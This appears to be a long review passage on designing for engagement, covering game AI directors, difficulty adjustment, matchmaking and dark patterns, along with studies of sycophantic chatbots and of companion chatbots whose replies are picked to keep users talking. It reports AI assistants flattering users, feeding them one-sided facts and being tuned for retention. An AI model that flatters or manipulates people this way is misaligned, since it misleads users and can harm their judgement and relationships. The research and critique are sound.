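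Removing the compliments might not help much. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from one-sided facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts did most to make opinions more extreme and certain. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of arguments on people's side predicted their choices better than flattery did.

A one-sided selection of facts is hard to notice because each fact can be true. Batista and Griffiths studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using a puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that each number is two more than the last, and 8, 10, 12 will seem to confirm it. To find the mistake, they would need to see something like 14, 4, 20, which fits the real rule but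 not their guess.

People got similar results with an ordinary GPT chatbot and with one instructed to give confirming examples. When they instead received random sequences that fit the rule they were trying to find, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

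## Why games make people struggle

Meier removed frustrations from *Civilization* one at a time, but a designer who removed all of them would have no game left. A player lost in a maze wants to know the way out, and a player with zombies at the door wants them to leave. Both players would soon be bored if they always got what they wanted.

The designers of *Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 game from the studio Valve, thought hard about which of players' wishes to refuse. In the game, four players fight through crowds of zombies from one safe room to the next. As Booth explains in *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, players are good at memorizing where a game puts its enemies and weapons. This helps them win, but it also removes the suspense and gives them one strategy that works every time. Teammates then expect each other to know the map, and a cooperative game turns into a race. Writing several fixed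 versions doesn't solve this, because players learn them all. Valve therefore had the program vary the contents of each map within limits. For example, it places three kinds of event (a boss called the Tank, a boss called the Witch, and nothing) along the route in random order, never using the same one twice in a row.

Valve also made players helpless at times. The Hunter, an enemy designed to catch people who stray from the group, pins its victim to the ground. Nobody asks for this, but it gives a teammate the chance to be a hero, and Booth says in *Replayable Cooperative Game Design* that players really enjoy helping each other. He also warns that players rebel against heavy-handed punishment. Valve could have made the game damage players who left the group or teleport them back, but it used the Hunter instead, which players accept as part of a horror story.

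### The director in *Left 4 Dead*

An AI director is a game program that controls the timing of threats, rest and supplies to shape tension. Booth modelled the pacing of *Left 4 Dead* on *Counter-Strike*, an older shooter in which quiet, tense periods alternate with sudden fights. He concluded that constant combat tires players and long lulls bore them.

The director represents each Survivor's "emotional intensity" as a single number. The number rises when the Infected injure the player, in proportion to the damage, and when the player collapses or goes over a ledge. It also rises when an Infected dies nearby, and rises more the closer the death is. It falls gradually towards zero, but not while the Infected are attacking that player. The director then takes the highest of the four numbers and goes through four phases:

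1. Build Up: it sends wandering zombies, special enemies such as the Hunter, and mobs of 20 to 30 until the highest intensity passes a threshold.
2. Sustain Peak: it keeps up the full threat for another three to five seconds.
3. Peak Fade: it cuts new threats to a minimum and waits for the highest intensity to drop out of the peak range.
4. Relax: it keeps threats low for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has travelled far enough, and then returns to Build Up.

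In an example cycle with invented numbers, any intensity above 70 counts as a peak. A player's intensity rises by one point for each point of health lost, and by 10 points divided by the distance in metres for each nearby death. When nobody is attacking, intensity falls by two points a second.

| Time | Event (illustrative) | Highest intensity | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The team enters a quiet street | 0 | Build Up |
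| 0:40 | A mob of 25 attacks | 0 | Build Up |
| 0:55 | One player has lost 30 health, and six zombies have died two metres from her | 60 | Build Up |
| 0:58 | She loses another 15 health | 75 | Sustain Peak |
| 1:02 | Another zombie dies two metres away, and the director stops sending mobs | 80 | Peak Fade |
| 1:12 | The last two zombies die two metres away | 90 | Peak Fade |
| 1:22 | Ten seconds have passed without an attack | 70 | Relax |
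| 2:02 | The 40-second rest ends | 0 | Build Up |

If the rest had started at 1:02, the remaining zombies would have used up the first ten seconds of it. Booth included Peak Fade to prevent this.

Because the director uses the highest of the four numbers, the whole team gets a rest when one player is in trouble, even if an expert on the team would rather keep fighting. The team can still run into a Tank while it is recovering, because Booth exempted bosses from the pacing system. The game suffered too much without them.

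Hamlet's Comfort Zone policy allowed occasional swings in danger, whereas Valve's director produces them on purpose. But the director measures intensity only from events such as injuries and deaths, so it doesn't detect the fear players can feel before anything happens. The Witch sobs in the distance to create dread, yet a player creeping past her in terror may have an intensity of zero.

Booth calls the estimate crude, "yet the resulting pacing works". His evidence is that the game sold more than 2.5 million retail copies and won over 40 industry awards in its first six months. People clearly liked *Left 4 Dead*, but they may have liked its teamwork or its zombies rather than its pacing. Testing the director would require comparing the game with a version that lacks it.

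### Flow and the best level of difficulty

A popular explanation for why people enjoy struggling is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow. In its simplest form, the theory is that people become absorbed in a task when its challenge matches their skill, anxious when it is too hard, and bored when it is too easy. Each player should therefore enjoy a game most at a particular level of difficulty, and less as it gets harder or easier than that.

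The children who played Bug-Smasher fit this prediction fairly well, since the quicker ones tended to prefer the more spread-out bugs.

Lomas and colleagues' large experiments are evidence against flow, since people nearly always played the number game longer when it was easier. One possible defence of flow is that averages hide individual differences. Suppose a beginner's enjoyment is 10 at difficulty 3, an expert's is 10 at difficulty 7, and each loses one point per level away from their favourite. Their average enjoyment is then 8 at every level from 3 to 7, so a designer looking at the average would see no single best level, even though each player has a clear favourite.

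That defence doesn't work for Robb and Zhang's experiment, where adapting the game to each player did not significantly increase flow or enjoyment. The adaptation may have been poor, or the benefit too small to detect. Still, the experiment tested the theory more directly than a comparison of fixed levels, and the results did not support it.

People may also enjoy a struggle more when they have chosen it. In the follow-up to Lomas and colleagues' work, moderate difficulty was the most motivating only for players who chose their own level.

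None of these experiments tested Booth's idea, which is about the order of hard and easy moments. A game that is moderately hard throughout could have the same average difficulty as one that alternates between mobs and quiet stretches. Players might enjoy one much more than the other, and a search for the best difficulty level would not reveal the difference.

### A director that offered players what they chose

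*Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale* (Yu, Guzdial and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI director that instead tried to learn which activities each player preferred and offer more of them. The researchers built it with the studio Inflexion Games, whose designers had proposed the idea, and published the outcome as a negative result.

Players of *Nightingale* picked up quests from a job board that showed three at a time. There were 101 quests of four types: building, crafting, killing and acquiring materials. A program can make 166,650 different boards of three from 101 quests, far too many to learn about one by one, but only 20 combinations of types. The director therefore learned about types. It gave each group of similar boards a score, Q, which rose when the player accepted quests, and picked the group with the highest value of

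Q + c√(ln t / N)

where t is the number of boards so far, N is how often the director has tried that group, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for groups it knows little about. With c = 1 after 20 boards, a group with a score of 1.5 and ten tries has a value of 2.05. A group with a score of 1.2 and only three tries has a value of 2.20, so the director would try that one next.

The developers' friends and family played an unfinished version of the game over one weekend. Some played with the director and others with random quests, which the studio's designers considered standard practice.

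| | AI director | Random quests |
|---|---|---|
| Usable player profiles | 75 | 133 |
| Median playing time | 117 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Mean playing time | 211 minutes | 263 minutes |
| Acceptance rate, averaged over players | 28.5% | 27.5% |

People with random quests played significantly longer, and the difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also give acceptance rates of 12% for the director and 9% for random quests. These appear to be averages over the four quest types, which would explain why they are so much lower. Only 16 of the usable profiles had survey answers, too few to show what players thought.

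Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for why players with random quests played longer. Finding a good quest only some of the time may be more motivating than finding one every time, as with other unpredictable rewards. Or players may have had no real preferences to learn, because the killing and crafting parts of the game were unfinished. A third possibility is that players with random quests played longer partly because they had to search more, since people could close and reopen the board until they saw something they wanted.

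The comparison has another weakness. A technical error switched some players between the two systems, so the researchers excluded 44 profiles. If the researchers meant to split players evenly, a split as uneven as 75 to 133 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. So something other than chance probably affected who ended up in each group, and it may have affected playing time too. The experiment gives no evidence that offering players their favourite activities improved the game, and only weak evidence that it made the game worse.

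### Chatbots that challenge people

Valve only needed players to enjoy the struggle. Users might enjoy a chatbot that disagrees with them without benefiting from it, or vice versa, so enjoyment and benefit need separate evidence.

In October 2026 Hall and Hart published an experiment on this in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, one challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default behaviour.

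People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This agrees with Naveed and Fain's finding that sycophantic versions of an assistant got no higher ratings than the ordinary version.

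The experiment is good evidence that people enjoy a conversation less when they are challenged, at least in one about a relationship. The evidence that being challenged helps them is weaker. Hall and Hart treated long, detailed replies as a sign of mental effort, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. Participants judged their own learning, and as Lee points out, the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

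### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies from 2026 on what happens when people return to their friends and families after a conversation with AI. Its title combines results from two of the studies, and the finding about effort comes from a single conversation.

In that study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Afterwards, the sycophantic group expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, which means a random member of the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random member of the neutral group about 55% of the time. The sycophantic group also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. The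 researchers measured expectations, not how the later conversations went.

The finding about satisfaction comes from the three-week study. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. They asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations, mostly about things they might regret, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral AI. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

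The researchers think people were comparing the AI with their friends. Those who used the neutral AI felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the gap independently of the AI's other features. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to examine but not as one of their main tests. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

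A further study of 1,099 people found that, after one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one. This makes it more likely that the disapproving AI caused some of the larger effects in the *Science* experiments.

The challenging AI was not clearly the best either. People who used the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful, and emotional well-being over three weeks did not differ among users of the three kinds of AI.

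### Antagonistic AI and the risk that people leave

Researchers at Harvard and the University of Montréal have proposed what they call antagonistic AI, systems that confront users, disagree with them or challenge their ideas. The proposal borrows from therapy, debate and business, where people sometimes seek out opposition (Winecoff, 2025, *Artificial Sweeteners*). Its supporters hope such systems could interrupt unhelpful patterns of thought, build resilience and improve reasoning. Winecoff is sympathetic, as long as the AI pushes back thoughtfully and users have agreed to it. But she warns that users may stop using the AI if they feel it is constantly picking a fight.

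Her worry is reasonable. Hall and Hart's participants were less willing to return to the challenging chatbot, and people in the *Science* experiments preferred the agreeable AI even though they became "less empathetic", according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). In the last of the five studies on human interaction, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled AIs and chose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave objective advice.

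The other 45% preferred an AI that did not take their side, split fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging versions. A company that offered only flattery would ignore this large minority. In the three-week study, about 16% of people with an AI did not finish all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. However, the researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can switch to a friendlier one without losing a bonus.

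Even if people stayed, constant opposition might not help them much. The disagreeable chatbots that Hedrih describes made people less sure of their political opinions, which helps only those who were already too certain. An opponent can raise a fact the user had missed, so Lee goes a little too far in arguing that a chatbot that always disagrees is as useless as one that always agrees. But if a chatbot objects to every plan, the user can't tell from the objection alone whether this plan is bad.

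An assistant could also limit how long its resistance lasts, as Booth's director does. For example, it could raise its strongest objection to a business plan, let the user answer it, and then help improve the plan. *Left 4 Dead* players put up with the mob partly because they know it will end, and users might put up with criticism for the same reason. The chatbot experiments didn't test this, because each chatbot kept to one style throughout.

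## Optimizing for return visits and time spent

Booth gave players of *Left 4 Dead* a rest between fights because he thought constant combat would tire them. A company that runs a free mobile game can instead test such a choice by giving half its players a longer rest, counting how many in each half come back the following week, and keeping the version that brings back more. These counts cover every player, arrive within days, and are closely tied to income.

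In 2017, researchers at the publisher Electronic Arts described two ways to optimize a game for measures such as return visits and time spent. One adjusts the difficulty of a puzzle, and the other chooses a player's opponents.

### Difficulty that prolongs play

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) argued that earlier systems such as Hamlet helped players out of immediate trouble but had no numerical long-term goal. Without one, designers could not work out how much help was best. Xue and colleagues chose a goal that a program could calculate, the number of rounds a person plays before leaving for good.

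They worked on a puzzle game in which players line up pieces of the same colour and must pass each of more than 200 levels in order. A player's position is the level, k, and the number of the current attempt at it, t. After each round, the player wins and moves up, loses and tries again, or quits. The expected number of rounds still to come is

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a) R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b) R(k, t+1)

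where w is the chance of winning, a is the chance of quitting after a win, and b is the chance of quitting after a loss. The 1 counts the current round. The researchers estimated a and b from past players, treating anyone who stayed away for seven days as having quit. The program starts at the end of the game and works backwards, choosing the w at each position that makes R largest.

R is linear in w, so the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest setting available, unless all settings are equally good. Suppose players who carry on play an average of 40 more rounds after a win and 41 after a loss, because a loss means repeating the level. If 2% of players quit either way, the average across all players is 39.2 more rounds after a win and 40.2 after a loss, so the program picks the hardest setting. Now suppose that after a dozen failures, 8% of players quit if they lose again and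 the rest play about 40 more rounds. The average after a loss is then 36.8, lower than the 39.2 after a win, so the program picks the easiest setting. This objective can therefore favour making people fail for as long as they will put up with it, whereas a designer who believed in flow would look for a moderate difficulty.

The program changed the difficulty by choosing among 100 starting arrangements of the pieces. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest arrangement and 15% with the hardest. Xue and colleagues preferred this method to lowering the target score, which players would notice when they retried a level. Like Dill, they thought visible help would spoil the win.

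EA tested the system on the game's players for about six months, comparing it with random arrangements. The total number of rounds played per day was 4.4% to 7.9% higher with the system, depending on the phase of the test and the type of phone, and time spent playing was 4.4% to 9.0% higher. Revenue did not change significantly, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the system mostly keeping players who were unlikely to spend money. They did not report whether players enjoyed the game more.

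A later experiment did find a financial benefit. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, followed more than 300,000 players of a similar puzzle game for 12 weeks. Some players at risk of leaving received increasingly easy puzzles. They bought less help in the easier rounds, but they stayed longer and spent more overall, partly to get past barriers between groups of levels. Easier puzzles can therefore serve both players and the company, at least between barriers.

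### Opponents chosen to keep people playing

Online games usually match people of similar skill, on the theory that close matches are the most enjoyable. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed choosing opponents by how likely each player is to quit afterwards. If c(i, j) is the chance that player i quits after facing player j, the program looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total of

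c(i, j) + c(j, i).

It first uses a skill rating to predict who will win, then a second model to predict how likely each player is to quit after that result, given their recent matches. Four players can be paired up in only three ways and 100 players in more than 10⁷⁸, but known algorithms can find the best set of pairs without checking them all.

How much a win helps to keep someone playing depends on their recent results. In one EA game, 5.1% of people who had lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week, compared with about 2.7% of those who had lost two and then won. The third result made less difference to people who had won the first two, with 3.7% stopping after another win and 4.9% after a loss.

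With these rates, the fairest pairing can result in more players stopping than another pairing would. Suppose Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost twice, perhaps to even stronger opponents, and Cara and Dan are weak players who have each won twice.

| Player | Skill | Last two matches | Quits after a win | Quits after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Strong | Two losses | 2.7% | 5.1% |
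| Ben | Strong | Two losses | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Cara | Weak | Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Dan | Weak | Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |

This example assumes that there are no draws, that equal players each win half the time, and that a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time.

The fair pairing is Ana against Ben and Cara against Dan. One of the strong players must win and the other lose, so their chances of quitting add up to 7.8%. For the weak players the total is 8.6%. Across 1,000 such groups of four, 164 people would quit.

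The program could instead pair Ana with Cara and Ben with Dan. In each match, the two players' chances of quitting would add up to 7.6% if the strong player wins and 8.8% if the weak player wins, for a weighted average of 7.72%. Across 1,000 groups, 154 people would quit, ten fewer than with even matches, so the program would choose this pairing. But Cara's and Dan's chances of winning would fall from 50% to 10%, and each would become slightly more likely to quit.

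If the strong players had won twice and the weak ones had lost twice, the uneven pairing would lose 174 people and the fair one would lose fewer. So the objective leads to fair pairings only when they keep more people.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches among 1.68 million people. The simulation counted players as staying if they played again within eight hours. With pools of 200 to 500 people, the method kept about 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. With a pool of 100, it kept 1.2% fewer. Chen and colleagues attributed this to chance, but averaging over 10,000 simulated rounds should have removed most of the random variation. Including that result would roughly halve the average gain.

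They also calculate that a gain of 0.7% per round would grow to 15% over 20 rounds. But only about half the simulated players stayed after each round, and at that rate about two in a million would still be playing after 20.

A more basic weakness is that the simulation used the same model to pair players and to determine which ones quit. Only a test on real players could show whether losing streaks cause people to leave or are simply more common among people who would have left anyway.

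### Matchmaking on live players

Some companies have since run such systems in real games. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a matchmaking system designed for engagement and deployed in two games. *CUPID* (2024) describes one for team battle games that aims for fairer matches and gives more people the position they want. In a live test, people also played more battles with it, so improving fairness can raise engagement too.

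Other results still come from models. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* reports that taking recent results into account when pairing players could raise engagement by 4% to 6% compared with matching by skill. According to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), the estimate is based on 5.4 million past matches from the chess site Lichess. Lichess players did not receive the new pairings.

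The largest public experiment on matchmaking supports skill matching. In early 2024, Activision gave skill less weight for half of the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, a team shooter, without telling them (Video Games Chronicle, *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests*, 2024). Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports that after a month, fewer of the least skilled 90% returned within 14 days than in the control group, while the most skilled tenth returned more often. Quitting mid-match rose for 80% of players, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone.

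In an earlier test, Activision kept close skill matching for the least skilled quarter of players and relaxed it for the rest. The number of people playing still fell within two weeks. Activision argues that if weak players leave, average players become the new weak players and leave in turn. The experiments were too short to show this.

Activision compared more skill matching with less in *Call of Duty*, but did not try a system that also considers winning and losing streaks, so its results don't refute Chen and colleagues. Still, skill matching kept about as many players as random pairing in most of Chen and colleagues' simulations, whereas real *Call of Duty* players clearly responded to it. One possible reason is that a weak player in a team shooter can spend a whole match being killed by much better opponents.

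Activision also tried matching by skill more strictly. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse experience, so the company did not adopt the change. A program designed only to minimize quitting might have adopted it. Activision says it cannot measure fun directly, so it infers fun from how long people keep playing, how often they quit, what they say in surveys and how matches turn out. Players report less fun in surveys where quitting is more common, which gives the company some reason to trust the other measures.

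In a November 2020 lawsuit over difficulty adjustment, players alleged that EA secretly made the footballers in *FIFA Ultimate Team* perform worse than their listed abilities so that people would buy more packs of random footballers, according to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*. EA gave the players' lawyers technical details to show that it did not use difficulty adjustment in the Ultimate Team modes of its sports games. The players dropped the case on February 11, 2021, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped*.

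EA's denial is consistent with Xue and colleagues' experiment, which took place in a puzzle game. EA does hold a patent, *Realtime Dynamic Modification and Optimization of Gameplay Parameters* (2017), on predicting how long someone will play and adjusting difficulty in ways that are hard to detect. Neither the patent nor the lawsuit, which the players dropped voluntarily, shows which games use the method.

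### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

The companion platform Chai optimized conversation for engagement, roughly as EA did with puzzles. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They tested three kinds of reward model, each of which picked the best of four draft replies. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the change over 30 days compared with a chatbot that had no reward model.

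| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to increase return visits. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. People may keep talking to a chatbot because they are still trying to get a decent answer, which would make them less inclined to return the next day. A company that measured only conversation length would have chosen the model that retained the fewest users.

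Explicit ratings were less useful. Of the messages users rated, 84% received the full four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. Adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%, although the replies were no worse.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbot was GPT-J, a small model from 2021 that often wrote poor replies, so picking the best of four could help a lot. The paper's summary gives a maximum increase in conversation length of 70%, but the largest in its text and tables is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better version of GPT-J. The retention figures are relative, so if 10% of users were still active after a month without the reward model, a 30% increase would make it 13%.

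Less public evidence exists about today's large assistants, though OpenAI has said it pays attention to return visits, and Meta chose to train on a signal linked to retention. In November 2025, The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people who tested the GPT-4o update OpenAI later withdrew were more likely to come back daily, which had counted in the update's favour. It also reported that an internal OpenAI memo from October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

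Companies use return visits to set goals and compare models. Chai went further and selected individual replies by how likely they were to keep the user talking. A company can also raise its number of daily users by making the assistant faster or more accurate, or by advertising it.

### When more use means less benefit

Irvine and colleagues assume that people use what they like. This assumption is common and often true, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses when it fails. The paper compares a website to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has finished it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

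In their model, a person looks at one item after another, such as a series of short videos. While still interested, the person gets an average value of v from each item but gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the chance of still being interested is q. Once interest ends, the person gains nothing more and would like to leave, but each item has a chance p of triggering an impulse to see another. The expected number of items per visit, T, and the net benefit, S, are

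T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when the person is interested, and the second covers the time when they would rather have left. People know roughly how their visits usually go, so they stop coming altogether if S would be negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Version of the site | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
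|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Harder to leave | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

(Calculations use q = 14/15 and p = 5/6 where the table shows 0.93 and 0.83.)

Two of these versions have visits of 15 items, but one gives people 50% more benefit than the original and the other gives them none. An A/B test of visit length would show no difference between them. If the company can change only p, the value that makes visits longest always leaves the user with zero net benefit. The company would see visits get longer until people suddenly stopped coming.

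The company in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it can observe T but not S, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. Impulse is also not always bad. Some changes make items both more tempting and more valuable. With these changes, use and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge.

In this model, return visits are a better guide than visit length because people weigh what they will get before deciding whether to visit. That fits the Chai results, where the two measures disagreed. But the model leaves out impulsive visits and assumes that heavy use doesn't change what people want later. If impulsive visits or such changes are common, return visits have the same flaw as time spent.

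The value of the alternatives, W, also matters. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Many couldn't afford a therapist or didn't want to burden their friends. They valued the support, and many kept using the assistants even though they worried about becoming dependent. One wished they had a person to talk to instead. The paper describes the assistants as optimized for engagement, but interviews with users can't establish what companies optimize for.

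These people's choices look better in the model. If W falls from 1 to 0.5 in the version that is harder to leave, visits are still 13 items long, but the net benefit rises from 2 to 8.5. Someone with poor alternatives may gain a lot from a product that wastes other people's time. But the 8.5 would be misleading if the product itself had made the alternatives worse. This should be checked, because in the three-week study, people with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions.

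### Playing time and well-being

Large studies have mostly not found that people who play more games feel worse, as we would expect if time spent were usually bad for them. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) used six weeks of playing records for 38,935 people, obtained from the publishers of seven games, and three surveys of the same people. It found little or no evidence that playing more made people feel better or worse. People's reasons for playing mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to tended to feel better, and those who felt they had to play tended to feel worse.

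This is much better evidence than surveys that ask people to estimate their own playing time, and it counts against the idea that every extra hour does harm. The evidence is also compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the same number of hours can come from interest or from difficulty stopping. An average close to zero could mean that games hardly affect anyone, or that some people gain while others lose. The result for motives somewhat supports the second possibility, but people who already feel bad may also be more likely to play out of compulsion.

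Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had been choosing to use social media every day were induced to stop. They did not become less happy, and some became happier.

The well-being studies also did not compare games tuned for retention with games that weren't. The effect of such tuning on any one player may be small. For someone who plays half an hour a day, the largest increase in EA's puzzle experiment would add less than three minutes, and part of that increase probably came from people who would otherwise have stopped playing. With a chatbot, a reward model that selects replies to prolong a conversation can change the advice a person receives even if the conversation gets no longer, so measuring the extra minutes is not enough.

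## Designs that press people to stay or pay

A player may start another round because they want to play it, or because they would lose something by stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues' model represents the difficulty of leaving as a single number, p. Game designers have several ways to raise p, and companion chatbots now have versions of most of them.

### How the techniques work

The oldest technique is the unpredictable reward. Suppose a game gives a reward for every tenth monster defeated. A player who has just received one knows that the next is ten monsters away, so this is a natural time to stop. If each monster instead has a one-in-ten chance of dropping a reward, the average wait is always ten monsters, even straight after a reward or after 30 failures, so no moment is a better time to stop than any other. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and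 B. F. Skinner reported that pigeons paused after each reward when food came after a fixed number of pecks. When the number was unpredictable, they pecked fast and hardly paused. People can think about odds in ways that pigeons can't, so the comparison is limited.

Daily rewards give players something for logging in, and a streak makes the size of the reward depend on not missing a day. Suppose a game gives 10 coins on the first day, 20 on the second and so on up to a maximum of 70, and starts again from 10 if the player misses a day. A player at the maximum who skips one day loses 70 coins that day and another 210 while climbing back, a total of four days' income. *A fair digital future at risk*, by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), lists streaks among the designs that pressure users to return. A streak will also improve a game's retention figures even if nobody enjoys the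 game more.

Some games go further and take away what an absent player already has. *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) describes how *FarmVille*, a Facebook farming game, did this. Players planted crops that took a set number of real hours to ripen. Most crops withered within about a day if nobody harvested them, so players had to fit their day around the farm. *Animal Crossing* also runs on real time, but a player who misses a certain shopkeeper's visit only loses a chance to buy special clothes.

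*FarmVille* also used people's sense of duty to each other. A player with fewer than eight "neighbours" could hardly advance without paying. One man wrote that his mother joined because a friend needed a neighbour, and then recruited his father, two of her sisters, his fiancée and him. Soon they were all planning their days around harvests and inviting friends of their own.

A loot box is a box, card pack or "pull" that a player buys without knowing what it contains. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the character a player wants. Players would spend an average of $200 to get the character, but 37% would still not have it after spending $200, and 13% after spending $400.

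Many games limit bad luck by guaranteeing the prize after a certain number of failures, much as Blizzard raised the odds for unlucky players in *World of Warcraft*. With a guarantee on the 90th box, the average cost falls to $119 and nobody pays more than $180. This kind of rule relieves frustration when attempts are free, but when each attempt costs money, it can also keep people spending by making it harder to give up. A player who has opened 80 boxes without success is certain to get the character for at most $20 more. Anyone who thinks it is worth $20 has a good reason to continue, even if they would never have agreed to pay $180.

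### Which designs count as dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that leads users to act against their own interests or intentions. Zagal and colleagues developed a definition for games by correcting two simpler ones.

Zagal and colleagues first defined dark patterns as those a game's creator uses on purpose to give players a negative experience. That definition would include *Painstation*, which punishes mistakes with electric shocks and burns, even though its players know what will happen. So they added that the player has not consented. But players of the horror game *Eternal Darkness* don't consent in advance to its fake messages about crashes and deleted files, and they enjoy the scare. The final definition therefore also requires that the experience be against the player's best interests. By this standard, Zagal and colleagues don't count rubber-banding in racing games as a dark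 pattern, because the deception is meant to make the race more exciting.

They sort the patterns by what the player loses.

| What the player loses | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Grinding | Killing the same enemies repeatedly to gain a level |
| Time | Playing by appointment | Crops that wither |
| Money | Pay to skip | Energy that runs short as a city grows, unless the player buys more |
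| Money | Pre-delivered content | Twelve fighters already on the disc that cost $20 to unlock |
| Money | Monetized rivalries | Paid advantages in a contest for a high score |
| Social standing | Social pyramid schemes | Progress that depends on recruiting friends |
| Social standing | Impersonation | A notice that a friend sent a gift she never sent |

The last of these resembles Papaya's bots, which posed as paying customers.

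Loot boxes are not on the list, and Zagal and colleagues say that gambling is not a dark pattern because the gambler has presumably made an informed decision to take part, even if the odds are bad. They also think a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent. They suggest that this is why most of their examples came from new kinds of games, whose tricks players had not yet learned to recognize. Another possible reason is that critics who grew up with arcade machines are more forgiving of games that charge players to continue than of games that make them recruit friends as neighbours.

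The requirement of intention is a bigger problem. It separates a dark pattern from a mistake, but an outsider can rarely prove what a designer intended. And if a company tests 50 versions of a reward screen and keeps the one that brings back the most players, it may end up with a screen that is manipulative even though nobody intended it to be. A definition based on a design's effects on people would cover that case.

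### Gambling machines, gamification and value capture

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll gives a reason to doubt that gamblers consent in the way Zagal and colleagues assume. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), she spent years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas, interviewing gamblers and the people who build the machines. Heavy players told her that they played mainly to stay in what they called the machine zone, a state in which they stopped thinking about time, money and other people, rather than to win. Even a big win could be a nuisance if it interrupted play.

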